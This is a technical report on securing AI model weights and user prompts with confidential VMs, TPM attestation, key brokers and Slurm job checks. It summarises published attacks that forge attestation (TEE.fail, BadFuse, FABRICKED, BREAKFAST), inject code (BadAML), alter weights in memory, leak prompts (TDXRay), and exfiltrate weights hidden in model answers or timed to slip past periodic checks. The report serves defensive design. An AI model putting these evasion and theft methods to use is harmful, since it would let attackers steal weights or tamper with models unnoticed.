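If B fails, Slurm drains B and puts the job back in the queue on hold. The batch script never starts, and A becomes available for other work. Under Kubernetes, by contrast, A's pod could hold its GPUs while waiting for B. The broker also withholds the key from A.

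When the job ends, a matching script called the epilog should delete the keys and close the encrypted storage. Slurm runs the epilog on every node in the allocation, including nodes where the job never started a step.

### What root can still do

| Attacker | Action | Result with an outside broker |
|---|---|---|
| Root on a login machine | Submits a job in an employee's name | The company never registered the job, so the broker refuses |
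| Root on an unapproved node | Replaces the prolog with a script that always succeeds | Slurm starts the job, but the broker has no valid evidence and refuses |
| Root on the controller | Removes the prolog or sends the job to an unapproved node | The broker refuses for the same reason |
| Root on the controller | Changes the commands in a registered job | Both machines pass, and the changed commands can copy the data |
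| Root on an approved node | Reads the data or key from memory after release | The broker cannot prevent this |

If the key were on the shared file system and Slurm decided who could use it, all five attacks would succeed. The controller is the most valuable target. *Slurm configuration*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), describes a setup in which nodes fetch their configuration from the controller when they start. An intruder on that controller could remove the prolog from every node with one change.

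An attack that changes the job's commands works because approved software on the node runs the commands the controller sends, much as Kata's agent originally carried out the host's requests. To prevent this, the node has to check that the commands come from the data's owner.

A TPM does not protect data in memory from root. To get that protection, the job needs a confidential VM whose approved software gives outsiders no way to log in or run commands as root.

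### The secure workflow at GWDG

Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater and colleagues at GWDG, a scientific computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, built a system that checks who wrote the commands. They designed it for medical and other sensitive data. They assume that an attacker can gain root on any machine users can reach, but they trust the user's own computer and the image server, which stores the system software the nodes load at startup.

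The user encrypts the data and the program's container on their own computer, uploads them to the shared file system, and sends the keys separately to a HashiCorp Vault server. The user then encrypts the batch script, which contains a token for retrieving the keys, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the user's computer.

Slurm schedules this script like any other. On the chosen node, the prolog checks the signature before any of the user's commands run. If the signature is wrong, the site can cancel the job or quarantine the node. If it is valid, a program on the node decrypts the script, uses the token to get the keys, and opens the data and the container. A job that an intruder submits in someone else's name fails the signature check, and an intruder who copies the script from the file system cannot read it.

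The token works only once, so if a thief uses it first, the real job can't get its keys, and that failure alerts the user. Vault's front end also sends keys only to the addresses of secure nodes. These nodes don't run an SSH service or the usual monitoring.

In our company's design, GWDG's signature check would need to move out of the prolog. By default, the batch script is already on the node when the prolog runs, but with `DeferBatch` the controller sends it only after every prolog has finished. The company could put the check in a required SPANK plugin or in the program that requests the data key.

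#### Extending it to several machines

*Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher and colleagues, 2023) extends the workflow to jobs on several nodes. One process retrieves the keys with the single-use token and sends them to the others over the cluster's fast network. This traffic is unencrypted because encryption would add delay. To protect it, the network's switches and adapters block packets between secure and ordinary nodes, and only a protected management server can change which nodes belong to each group.

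A node therefore receives the keys because it belongs to the right network group, without having to prove what software it started. The design has no hardware attestation, so an administrator who controls the image server could install altered software on every secure node and collect the data. Measured boot and an outside verifier would expose such a change if the reference values came from someone other than that administrator. Nolte and colleagues left trusted execution environments to future work.

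#### What the tests showed

| Test | Ordinary workflow | Secure workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time per job, average of 1,000 runs | None | 6.63 seconds |
| Analysing one night's sleep recording, median | 213.5 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Sequential writing, one node | 2.8 GiB/s | 0.6 GiB/s |
| Sequential reading, one node | 2.2 GiB/s | 0.6 GiB/s |
| Sequential writing, 80 nodes | 9.2 GiB/s | 6.0 GiB/s |
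| Sequential reading, 80 nodes | 8.7 GiB/s | 3.2 GiB/s |

The single-node version uses encrypted disk images, but several nodes cannot safely write to the same image, so the 80-node tests used GoCryptFS, which encrypts individual files.

Nolte and colleagues emphasise the sleep analysis, in which a machine-learning program ran at 97% of its normal speed, and call it a worst case. But this analysis places little demand on storage. The full dataset is 104 GB from 292 people, or about 360 MB per person, and the program takes more than three minutes per recording. It therefore reads less than 2 MB per second on average, which even the slowest encrypted disk in these tests can easily supply.

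Large AI models read far more. Loading 640 GB of weights onto one machine would take about 17 minutes at 0.6 GiB/s and about 4.5 minutes at 2.2 GiB/s. Training jobs also have to save new weights regularly. The single-node tests used an old Linux kernel. In a separate test with a newer kernel and data held in memory, encrypted writing reached about 80% of the unencrypted speed. A current system may lose less speed, but the company should measure this on its own storage.

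According to the *Secure HPC* documentation, GWDG now offers the workflow for batch jobs that run without user interaction, and each secure node must authenticate with its own private key before it gets the data. This key identifies the machine but not the software running on it.

### HPCS and the missing TPM

CSC, Finland's national computing centre, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise tried to add more of the attestation chain on LUMI. Their open-source project, described in CSC's *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured*, combines Vault with SPIRE, the identity system covered earlier. A user encrypts a container and its data, then chooses which Unix users and nodes may read them. SPIRE is supposed to identify the node and the user before Vault releases the keys.

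The project aimed to use LUMI without changes by its administrators, and this weakened it considerably. As of March 2024, LUMI's nodes had no TPM, so HPCS used a placeholder service that gave a joining token to anyone who asked. Restricting data to certain nodes therefore offered no real protection. CSC also considered using Slurm to attest the nodes, but had not adopted this because it first needed to establish whether Slurm could be trusted. This caution was justified because an intruder on the controller could attest any machine.

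Fully encrypted containers did not work either, because they needed Linux features, including user namespaces, that LUMI had disabled or did not provide. HPCS instead decrypted the container just before it ran and kept only some directories, such as those for input and output data, encrypted during the job.

HPCS was still a development project in 2024, and its code last changed no earlier than May 2025, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (*HPCS High Performance Computing Secured*). Kielipankki's undated guide for researchers, *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services*, describes CSC's supercomputers as unsuitable for very sensitive data such as medical records. HPCS is useful mainly as a warning that good key-release software cannot compensate for nodes that cannot prove their state.

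### Slurm inside Kubernetes or confidential VMs

Some GPU clouds run Slurm on top of Kubernetes. Lulla's *How-To Add Prolog and Epilog Scripts on Crusoe Managed Slurm* describes one such service, in which each Slurm node is a pod on a GPU virtual machine. Kubernetes places each pod, and Slurm then assigns jobs to it.

When Slurm runs in a Kubernetes pod, Kubernetes' admission policies check the pod when it starts, but not the jobs Slurm receives later. A policy that permits only signed images would approve the pod's image once, and Slurm could then run any user's script in it. The site therefore needs Slurm's own checks for the jobs.

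On Crusoe's service, marking a Kubernetes node as closed to new pods also drains the corresponding Slurm node. An attestation controller could use this to keep new jobs off a machine that has failed a check.

Running Slurm on Kubernetes also gives more people a way to bypass the prolog. CoreWeave, another GPU cloud, stores prolog scripts in Kubernetes configuration objects and distributes them to every Slurm node. Anyone who can edit those objects can change or remove the attestation check across the cluster. Putting the Slurm pod in a confidential VM would not necessarily help, because an agent policy like the one in Contrast does not check the contents of configuration files that Kubernetes supplies. The attestation program and the script that calls it should therefore be part of the pod's approved image.

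Whichever scheduler picks the machine, the key broker still makes the binding decision about access to the weights.

With only two machines, our company could take the simpler option of renting confidential VMs and running its own small Slurm cluster inside them, with the controller in a third VM that needs no GPUs. The rental firm would supply the machines but have no root access to the controller or the nodes, and the broker would verify all three VMs. The company would still need signed scripts if it wanted protection from its own Slurm administrators. A national supercomputing centre cannot so easily give every research group its own cluster, so GWDG's combination of signed jobs and outside keys, with hardware attestation added, is more practical there.

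## What can change after the check has passed?

After the company's key broker has verified machine A and released the key, the inference service may run for weeks. Even if the hardware is genuine and every signature is valid, the evidence describes only what A had loaded when it took its measurements. It can therefore establish load-time integrity, which means that the machine loaded approved software, but not run-time integrity, which means that the machine is still executing that software unaltered.

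Changes after the check fall into four kinds.

| Change | Example | What helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New files | An intruder installs and runs another program | dm-verity protects the system disk, and Linux's IMA log records programs as they start | Writable storage (dm-verity), and scripts and data (IMA) |
| Altered memory | A debugger rewrites part of a running program | A confidential VM keeps the host out of its memory | Attackers inside the VM |
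| Unmeasured inputs | The host supplies harmful boot data | Hashing each input or limiting what it can do | Inputs the designers overlooked |
| Exploited bugs | A crafted request takes over the model server | Control-flow attestation | Attacks that change only data |

Repeated attestation can shorten the time that any of these changes goes unnoticed, but only if something measures the change.

### New files

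dm-verity, the Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over a disk, also works after startup. Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, explain that it divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes. Linux checks each block against the tree when it reads it, and the read fails if the hashes differ. An intruder therefore cannot replace a program on the protected disk, even with root rights.

The protection covers only that disk. Confidential Containers, for example, unpacks container images into the VM's memory, so an intruder with enough rights inside the VM could change the unpacked files without modifying a protected block.

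Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) covers programs wherever they are stored. Before Linux runs a program or loads a shared library, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends the hash into register 10 of the TPM. A verifier can replay the log against the register, as it does with the boot log. The register accepts only additions, so an intruder who runs a program and then deletes it cannot remove the entry.

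This form of IMA records a program but does not stop it from running, so a verifier has to read the log and react. The verifier also needs a reference value for every program and library the machine may run. That is manageable for our company's VM, which runs one model server, but much harder on a Slurm node where researchers compile their own programs.

IMA can also miss scripts. If it measures only executable files, running a Python script adds the Python interpreter to the log but not the script, which the interpreter opens as ordinary data. Model weights and configuration files are missing from the log for the same reason. Operators can configure IMA to measure more files, but the log then grows and the verifier needs more reference values.

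An attacker who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording anything new, but can't erase what the TPM already holds. A simpler attack is to start the machine with IMA turned off. Gedela and Yaswanth's verifier guards against this by rejecting logs with fewer than 500 entries. Checking the measured kernel command line, which turns IMA on or off, would be more precise.

### Altered memory

Gedela and Yaswanth built TPM-Attest for multiplayer games on Linux. Game companies usually look for cheating with a driver that has full access to the player's machine. TPM-Attest instead requires the machine to prove, before each session, that it started approved software. The attacker is a player with root rights on their own computer, who is in much the same position as a hostile operator of a rented server.

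They attacked a demonstration game in six ways.

| Attack | Result | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the game's program and restart it | Blocked | 15.0 seconds |
| Edit the IMA log | Blocked | 15.1 seconds |
| Resend an old attestation report | Blocked | 0.1 seconds |
| Run the game in a VM with a software TPM | Blocked | 15.3 seconds |
| Write into the running game with a debugger | Succeeded | Never detected |
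| Put new code in memory that belongs to no file | Succeeded | Never detected |

Gedela and Yaswanth had predicted both failures. IMA acts when Linux loads a file, and neither memory attack loads one, so the log and the register stay the same. The system detected all 500 scripted tampering attempts, but these used only five methods, none of which altered a running program, so the result does not show whether it can detect attacks on memory.

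The result also applies to servers because Keylime, the attestation system for TPMs, relies on the same registers and log. Gedela and Yaswanth's comparison lists neither system as inspecting running memory. On an ordinary GPU server, a root user could attach a debugger to the model server and change its behaviour, and Keylime would still receive correct evidence.

A confidential VM changes who can carry out the attack. Root on the host cannot write to the VM's private memory, so the rental firm's administrators cannot attach a debugger to a program inside. But the hardware does not separate programs within the VM from each other. If an intruder takes over a program in the VM and gains root access there, both memory attacks work again.

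Gedela and Yaswanth recommend Kernel Lockdown, a Linux mode that stops root from altering the running kernel. In their discussion they present it as a way to cut off most memory injection, but in the notes to their results they write that it would only partly limit the debugger attack. The second description is more accurate, because Lockdown mainly protects the kernel and not ordinary programs. Linux has a separate setting that forbids attaching debuggers until the next restart. The company should turn on both in its VM image, where the measurements will cover them.

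#### Changing a model while it runs

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium applied the same idea to a model's weights. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations in which researchers altered the weights remotely. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and users would see no sign of it.

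Eclypsium calls the difference between the approved file and the altered state in memory an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Checking the file more carefully would not close this gap. NVIDIA supports digital signatures that users can verify before loading a model, but a signature remains valid when someone changes the copy in memory. The model server could periodically hash the weights in memory, but an attacker who can change the weights may also be able to change the hashing program, or restore the original values before it runs.

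Small changes to a model could be more useful to an attacker than false answers about politics. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a model could be biased to write code with weak certificate checks or choose unsafe software packages. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

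Confidential mode is meant to close that route by keeping the host out of the memory of both the VM and the GPU. According to 何, NVIDIA likewise said that strong protection of memory access blocks such attacks. The demonstration is therefore a good argument for using confidential mode, but it doesn't show that an attacker can defeat it.

Eclypsium and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in the result. Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), says that NVIDIA was a partner in the work and that such a compromise stays invisible to traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells monitoring for this layer and had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months earlier (Eclypsium, 2025), while NVIDIA sells the hardware with the memory protection. According to 何, two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. The basic claim is also hardly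 surprising, because software with enough rights over a machine's memory can change whatever is in it.

### Inputs that nobody measured

An approved program can behave badly if someone else chooses its inputs. Configuration files and environment variables are familiar examples, and Contrast's agent policy leaves both partly under the host's control. The boot data a host gives a VM is also an input, but is easier to overlook.

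Every VM needs a description of its virtual hardware. By convention, the hypervisor provides this as tables in a format called ACPI, which it generates to match the VM's memory, processors and devices. The tables can contain small programs in a language called AML. The VM's kernel runs these programs to set up its devices, and the programs can read and write memory.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hostile host can exploit this. The host supplies a table whose program overwrites part of the kernel, and the host's own code then runs inside the confidential VM. Memory encryption does not prevent the attack, because the VM's kernel does the writing. The attack does not change the VM's attestation evidence, so the broker would still release the key. Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows, and it does not depend on a particular make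 of processor.

Earlier systems trusted the hypervisor, so nobody had reason to treat these tables as dangerous. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a copy of a security advisory, confirms that Contrast was vulnerable even though its designers assumed a hostile host.

Takekoshi and colleagues consider three obvious remedies and find a drawback in each:

- Turning off ACPI would break compatibility with existing operating systems.
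- Closing the channel that delivers the tables would take away the host's ability to configure VMs flexibly.
- Measuring the tables would reveal a change, but somebody would still have to decide whether tables from an untrusted cloud provider are safe.

The last remedy is more practical for our company than for most customers because it rents two machines with one fixed configuration. It could review a single set of tables and approve their hash, while a customer with many VM sizes would have to review a separate set for each size.

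Takekoshi and colleagues' own solution, the AML sandbox, lets AML programs access only the unencrypted memory that a confidential VM shares with its devices, which is all that legitimate programs need. They tested it on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, where it stopped the attack and left normal functions intact. The sandbox made each memory access by an AML program take 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and happen mostly during startup.

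In April 2026, Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) proposed a patch that would build the same rule into the Linux kernel. Before approving a VM image, the company should check whether the image's kernel includes this protection, because an image without it can pass attestation and still be vulnerable to the attack.

#### Measuring data when a job uses it

Training data and model weights are inputs too, and a dataset can be too large to keep in protected memory. The Pile, a common training set, takes up more than 800 GB. A job reads records from outside storage as it needs them, so whoever controls the storage can swap a record after an initial check.

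*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes a system that measures data when it is used. If the dataset fits in the confidential VM's memory, the system hashes it once while loading it, because the host cannot alter it afterwards. Otherwise, the system measures each record when the job reads it.

Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would produce a different result each time. The system therefore uses a multiset hash, which depends on which records the job read and how often, but not on their order. A simplified version adds the records' hashes and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Records with the hashes 41, 17 and 58 give 19 in any order. If someone alters the second record so that its hash becomes 18, the result is 20.

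Property attestation proves a statement about a model, such as that a particular fine-tuning run on a particular dataset produced it. The VM puts measurements of the operation, its inputs, its outputs and the GPU's evidence into its TDX quote. A regulator or customer can then check the statement without seeing the data or the weights. On a TDX machine with an H100, the overhead for common operations stayed below 11%.

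Our company could use this after fine-tuning to prove which data had gone into the new weights. But the method relies on the software in the VM to measure the data correctly. An intruder who took over that software during the run could make it train on one record and report the hash of another. The proof also shows only which data was used, so somebody still has to judge whether the dataset was any good.

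### Bugs in approved code

All the software in a VM can match its reference values and still contain a flaw, as the vulnerable versions of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit did. An attacker who exploits such a flaw makes the approved program misbehave without replacing it.

The host can send malicious input to a confidential VM. The VM communicates with virtual disks and network cards that the host controls, through drivers written when the host was trusted. *VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) fed automatically generated input to 22 Linux drivers and found 50 bugs. This work led to several patches, and a current kernel will behave differently, but memory encryption still does not check the data that a VM accepts from outside. Including fewer drivers in the VM image leaves fewer bugs for the host to exploit.

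Control-flow attestation (CFA) can detect some attacks of this kind. Before a program runs, the verifier maps every legitimate jump between pieces of the program's code. A trusted component then records the jumps the program actually makes, and the verifier compares them with the map. A common attack overwrites a function's return address so that the program executes its own code in an order its developers never intended. This changes the sequence of jumps without changing the hashes of the code.

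CFA detects an attack after the fact. A related technique, control-flow integrity, blocks an illegitimate jump on the machine itself.

Most CFA systems cover only the processor, although a model does most of its work on the GPU. *WarpGuard*, a July 2026 paper written mostly at NVIDIA, extends the method to both. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, list five things an attacker could do:

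- Hijack the program on the processor.
- Hijack a program on the GPU, which other researchers had already shown to be possible.
- Alter a GPU program before the processor sends it to the GPU.
- Make the processor send a different, equally approved GPU program.
- Change the number of threads with which a GPU program starts, which can change its result.

Separate checks of the processor and GPU are not enough. In one example, a robot normally runs a model that detects obstacles, but an attacker makes it run another of the robot's models, which reports "no obstacle" for most images. Each program behaves normally, so neither check finds anything wrong. WarpGuard records which point in the processor's program started each GPU program, and a policy lists the GPU programs and thread counts allowed at each point.

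A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore makes one record per warp.

WarpGuard's prototype detected attacks on GPU programs and at the boundary between CPU and GPU. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe the overhead as moderate, but they tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, rather than a server with eight B200s. WarpGuard also relies on the operating system, the drivers and NVIDIA's CUDA software being uncompromised, so it would not detect an attacker who has taken over the operating system's kernel.

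It also leaves out attacks that inject new code into GPU memory, even though, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from memory that programs can write to. It excludes most attacks that change only data, which matters for AI because a model's weights are data. A GPU uses the same instructions to multiply matrices whatever numbers the matrices contain, so the Eclypsium demonstration would probably have left the control flow unchanged.

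### How long can a change go unnoticed?

Repeated attestation limits how long an attacker can work undisturbed. Let T be the interval between checks and r the response time, from the moment the machine produces its evidence to the moment someone stops it. A change that begins at a random time waits T/2 on average for the next check and at most T. A detectable change therefore lasts

T/2 + r on average, and T + r at worst.

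An attacker who can observe the checks will start just after one, so the company should plan for the worst case.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes Manifold Labs' network of confidential VMs, which repeats its checks about every 72 minutes. The table compares this interval with shorter ones. It assumes a response time of one minute and an attacker who copies 640 GB of weights over a 10 Gbit/s connection, which takes about eight and a half minutes.

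| Interval | Average duration | Worst case | Copied in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 37 minutes | 73 minutes | The whole model, more than eight times over |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 70% of the model |
| 30 seconds | 75 seconds | 90 seconds | 18% of the model |

If checks run every 72 minutes, the attacker would usually finish long before the next one. With a 30-second interval, most of the remaining delay comes from the response, so checking more often would achieve little. The check itself can be quick. Gedela and Yaswanth's first attestation took 15 seconds, including 12.2 seconds to read and hash a log of about 8,000 entries. Later checks needed only the new entries and took about three seconds.

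#### When a repeated check finds nothing

These figures apply only to measured changes. In Manifold Labs' network, the expected measurements cover the VM's boot chain. An intruder who takes over a program inside the VM doesn't change those measurements, so the next quote and every later one will still pass.

A change that someone undoes before the next check may also leave no trace. Suppose an intruder alters the model server in memory at 12:01, copies the weights, and restores the original code at 12:10. A memory scan at 12:12 would find nothing. With a scan every 72 minutes, an intruder who picked the time blindly would have about a 12% chance of being caught, and one who started just after a scan would not be caught. Scanning at unpredictable times prevents the intruder from timing the attack to avoid a scan, but with the same average interval the chance of detection is about 11%.

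Append-only records are much better at revealing what happened between checks. If the intruder runs a new program file, IMA's entry for it is still there at the next check. Restarting the machine clears the register, but a TPM counts restarts and includes the count in its signed reports, so a verifier can detect the restart. The company should have its VM record events as they happen rather than rely on periodic inspections of its current state.

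#### Slowing the theft

Slowing down copying is often easier than speeding up checks. In the example, the copy would take longer than 73 minutes if the company kept outgoing traffic below about 1.2 gigabits per second, and a text service needs far less than that. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for such limits, which is that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, no attack can steal more than 10 GB. It adds that text compresses much better than weights, so a defender who compresses the answers can set a stricter limit.

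*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who fully controls the inference server, so its attestation is no longer useful. The defender still has an advantage because the weights are large and the server's normal output is predictable. But users expect to send very many requests, which helps the attacker because a lot of data leaves the server legitimately.

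*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who hides the weights in those answers. The time needed depends on the size of the weights, the volume of answers and the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company's service sent 20 GB of answers a day and the attacker could use 1% of that volume, copying 640 GB of weights would take 3,200 days. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would reduce this to 320 days. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, the attacker would have about a 4% chance of copying the compressed weights undetected and almost no chance of copying the uncompressed ones.

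The limit has to be enforced outside the VM that holds the weights, since an intruder there could remove it. The rental firm's network equipment could enforce it against an outside intruder. To guard against the firm itself, the company needs a separate gateway, for example in another confidential VM, and the model's VM must encrypt its traffic so that only the gateway can read it. This doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the model's VM if the firm carries the VM's traffic around the gateway.

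#### Responding to a failed check

In Manifold Labs' network, a node has to pass each check to remain eligible for new work. Refusing new work does not protect weights that a running job has already decrypted. The company's broker can withhold further keys and revoke A's certificate, after which machine B and the gateway will refuse A's connections. The broker can also send the rental firm a request to shut A down, but the firm can ignore it if the firm is the attacker.

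None of this recovers weights that have already been stolen, and changing the encryption key protects only later versions of the model. The company should therefore calculate how much data A could have sent since its last good check. If that exceeds the size of the compressed weights, the company should assume that the attacker has the model.

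## When can the proof be false, or the boundary leak?

The company's key broker relies on two assumptions about the hardware: that only a genuine, protected machine can produce valid evidence, and that outsiders cannot learn what a confidential VM holds in memory. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 break both. Some let an attacker forge evidence that passes every check, and others extract secrets from a VM whose evidence is genuine.

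### Forged evidence from Intel machines

Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that records this traffic on current DDR5 memory, using second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

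The attacker needs physical access to one server and control of its operating system. With both, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that Intel certifies for each TDX platform. This key authenticates the quoting enclave, which normally signs the quotes. Anyone who has it can sign a quote with any measurements, even on a computer without a TEE. The servers had all of Intel's updates, so a verifier would have seen the best possible status.

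*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It also reports that one forged quote with nonsense measurements passed standard verification. Intel's library leaves the measurements for the caller to check, so a broker that checked them would have rejected that quote. But a forger can just as easily copy the approved measurements, which are often public.

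Forged processor evidence also makes the GPU's evidence unreliable. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs, then ran a notebook service and a language model's front end without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. Putting a hash of the GPU report in the processor quote's 64-byte field does not prevent this, because whoever forges the quote also controls that field.

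Chuang and colleagues had a narrower result on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where they recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential VM, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware.

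The attacker never has to go to the rental firm's data centre, so guards there do not solve this problem. They could buy a TDX server, extract its key at home and send the company's broker a forged quote. If the broker accepted any genuine Intel processor with approved measurements, it would release the key to the weights. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but the company encrypted them because it expected that someone might copy them.

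### AMD's version-bound keys

AMD raises the version number of its security processor's firmware when it fixes a flaw, and derives the signing key from that version. An attacker who has taken over old firmware should therefore be unable to pass it off as the updated version.

Every chip contains a secret root seed R, stored in fuses. Simplified to one piece of firmware, the secret behind the signing key for version v is

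K(v) = H applied 255 − v times to R

where H is a hash function. Version 10 receives the seed hashed 245 times, and version 9 receives it hashed 246 times. Firmware with version 10 can compute the secret for version 9 by hashing once more, but to find the secret for version 11 it would have to reverse the hash. The real chain covers three pieces of updatable software, each with its own version number.

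The protection depends entirely on keeping the seed R secret, because anyone who knows it can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD has not released.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Earlier researchers had done this by disturbing the chip's voltage, which generally meant opening the server, but Shen and Qin needed only software. Their attacker has root rights on the host and can rewrite the machine's firmware, for example through the remote management controller, as a hostile cloud operator could.

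The attack has two stages. In MilanLaunchy, the attacker rolls the security processor back to old firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, and runs their own code on the processor. In BadFuse, that code recovers the seed by writing to the fuses that hold it. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version.

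Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8, 2026, and include the reply in their appendix. AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that was already public.

The description is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow. AMD's 2021 fix never stopped a Milan machine from loading the old firmware, and no update can, because the code that loads it is permanently built into the chip. The fix raised the version number so that an attacker running the old firmware would get only an old key. BadFuse removes that limit, so a forged report can show whichever version the broker requires, and requiring a minimum firmware version no longer gives any protection on Milan. A company with valuable weights should have its broker refuse all Milan machines.

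Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. They found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips check the decrypted firmware before running it, which blocks the first stage.

### Two attacks through AMD's interconnect

Newer AMD chips have had other problems. A modern EPYC processor joins several pieces of silicon with a network that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from a group at ETH Zurich, attributes a new class of attack to the gap between this network's speed and security requirements.

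*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes the first such attack. SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory, and the security processor writes this table when the machine starts. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the startup firmware can redirect those writes so that they never reach memory. Without a proper table, the hypervisor can read and change a confidential VM's memory, switch on its debug mode and forge its attestation report. The attacker does not need physical access.

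The second attack needs only control of the hypervisor. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, change settings that the hypervisor is not allowed to change itself. This turned off a check that keeps devices out of confidential VMs. They then forged attestation and enabled debug mode on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time.

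AMD acknowledged both reports and assigned them public vulnerability numbers. Shen and Qin say AMD has responded to flaws of this kind with firmware and microcode updates that raise the version number. Unlike BadFuse, neither attack extracts the root seed, so an unpatched machine should still be unable to sign as a patched one. Requiring a minimum version is therefore a real defence against both attacks.

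Our company should not take much comfort from renting Intel machines. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because Intel's equivalent check is proprietary and undocumented, which made it infeasible to analyse. Intel's firmware has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review by Google, reports one that let the host fully compromise a confidential VM. Google also used its Gemini model to search the TDX code for vulnerabilities. If such searches find more flaws, operators will have to raise their firmware minimums more often.

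### Leaks from a VM with valid evidence

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still learn which parts a program reads, and that can be enough to reconstruct a user's prompt.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered text from inside a TDX VM by tracking which table entries a tokenizer visited. A tokenizer prepares text for a language model by looking up each word or fragment in a table and replacing it with a number. The table's layout follows from the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, so the attack could work backwards from the visited entries to the text. It combined signals from the processor's cache with the functions TDX gives a host for managing a VM's memory.

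Their attacker controls the hypervisor but never touches the hardware. The test used 500 questions, each of which the attacker could observe only once.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Full credit card details recovered, in a separate test | 79.2% | 93.6% |

All three Intel Xeon models that Hornetz and colleagues examined were affected. The GPU's confidential mode doesn't help, because tokenization happens on the CPU. The researchers informed Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, because all six publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference.

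The test conditions favoured the attacker. Each model had only about a billion parameters and ran in a VM with a single virtual processor. A server that handles hundreds of users at once would probably produce a noisier signal. Even so, the attacker needed about six hours to locate the table in memory, and would have to repeat the search after every restart. The model ran roughly ten times slower during the search. But Hornetz and colleagues describe faster methods, and an operator has plenty of time to search when a service runs for weeks.

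Intel and AMD left the problem to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programs inside the VM can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says the techniques are known and out of scope, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

Intel is right that a software fix exists. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the table with one whose access pattern looks the same for every word. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. At five microseconds per token, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take an extra 50 milliseconds. *OTRO* (2026) explores another tokenizer design with this property. But the fix protects users only if the company installs it, and ordinary attestation would not reveal that it was missing.

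TDXRay concerns prompts, not weights. The company's model therefore remains confidential even if its customers' questions do not.

#### A leak between neighbours

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports a leak that requires no control over the host. When two jobs use the same NVLink connections, each slows the other down, and performance counters record the traffic. A tenant can use either signal to infer what another tenant's GPUs are doing, even from a separate VM in a public cloud. The signals reveal when and how much the GPUs communicate, but not the data they exchange.

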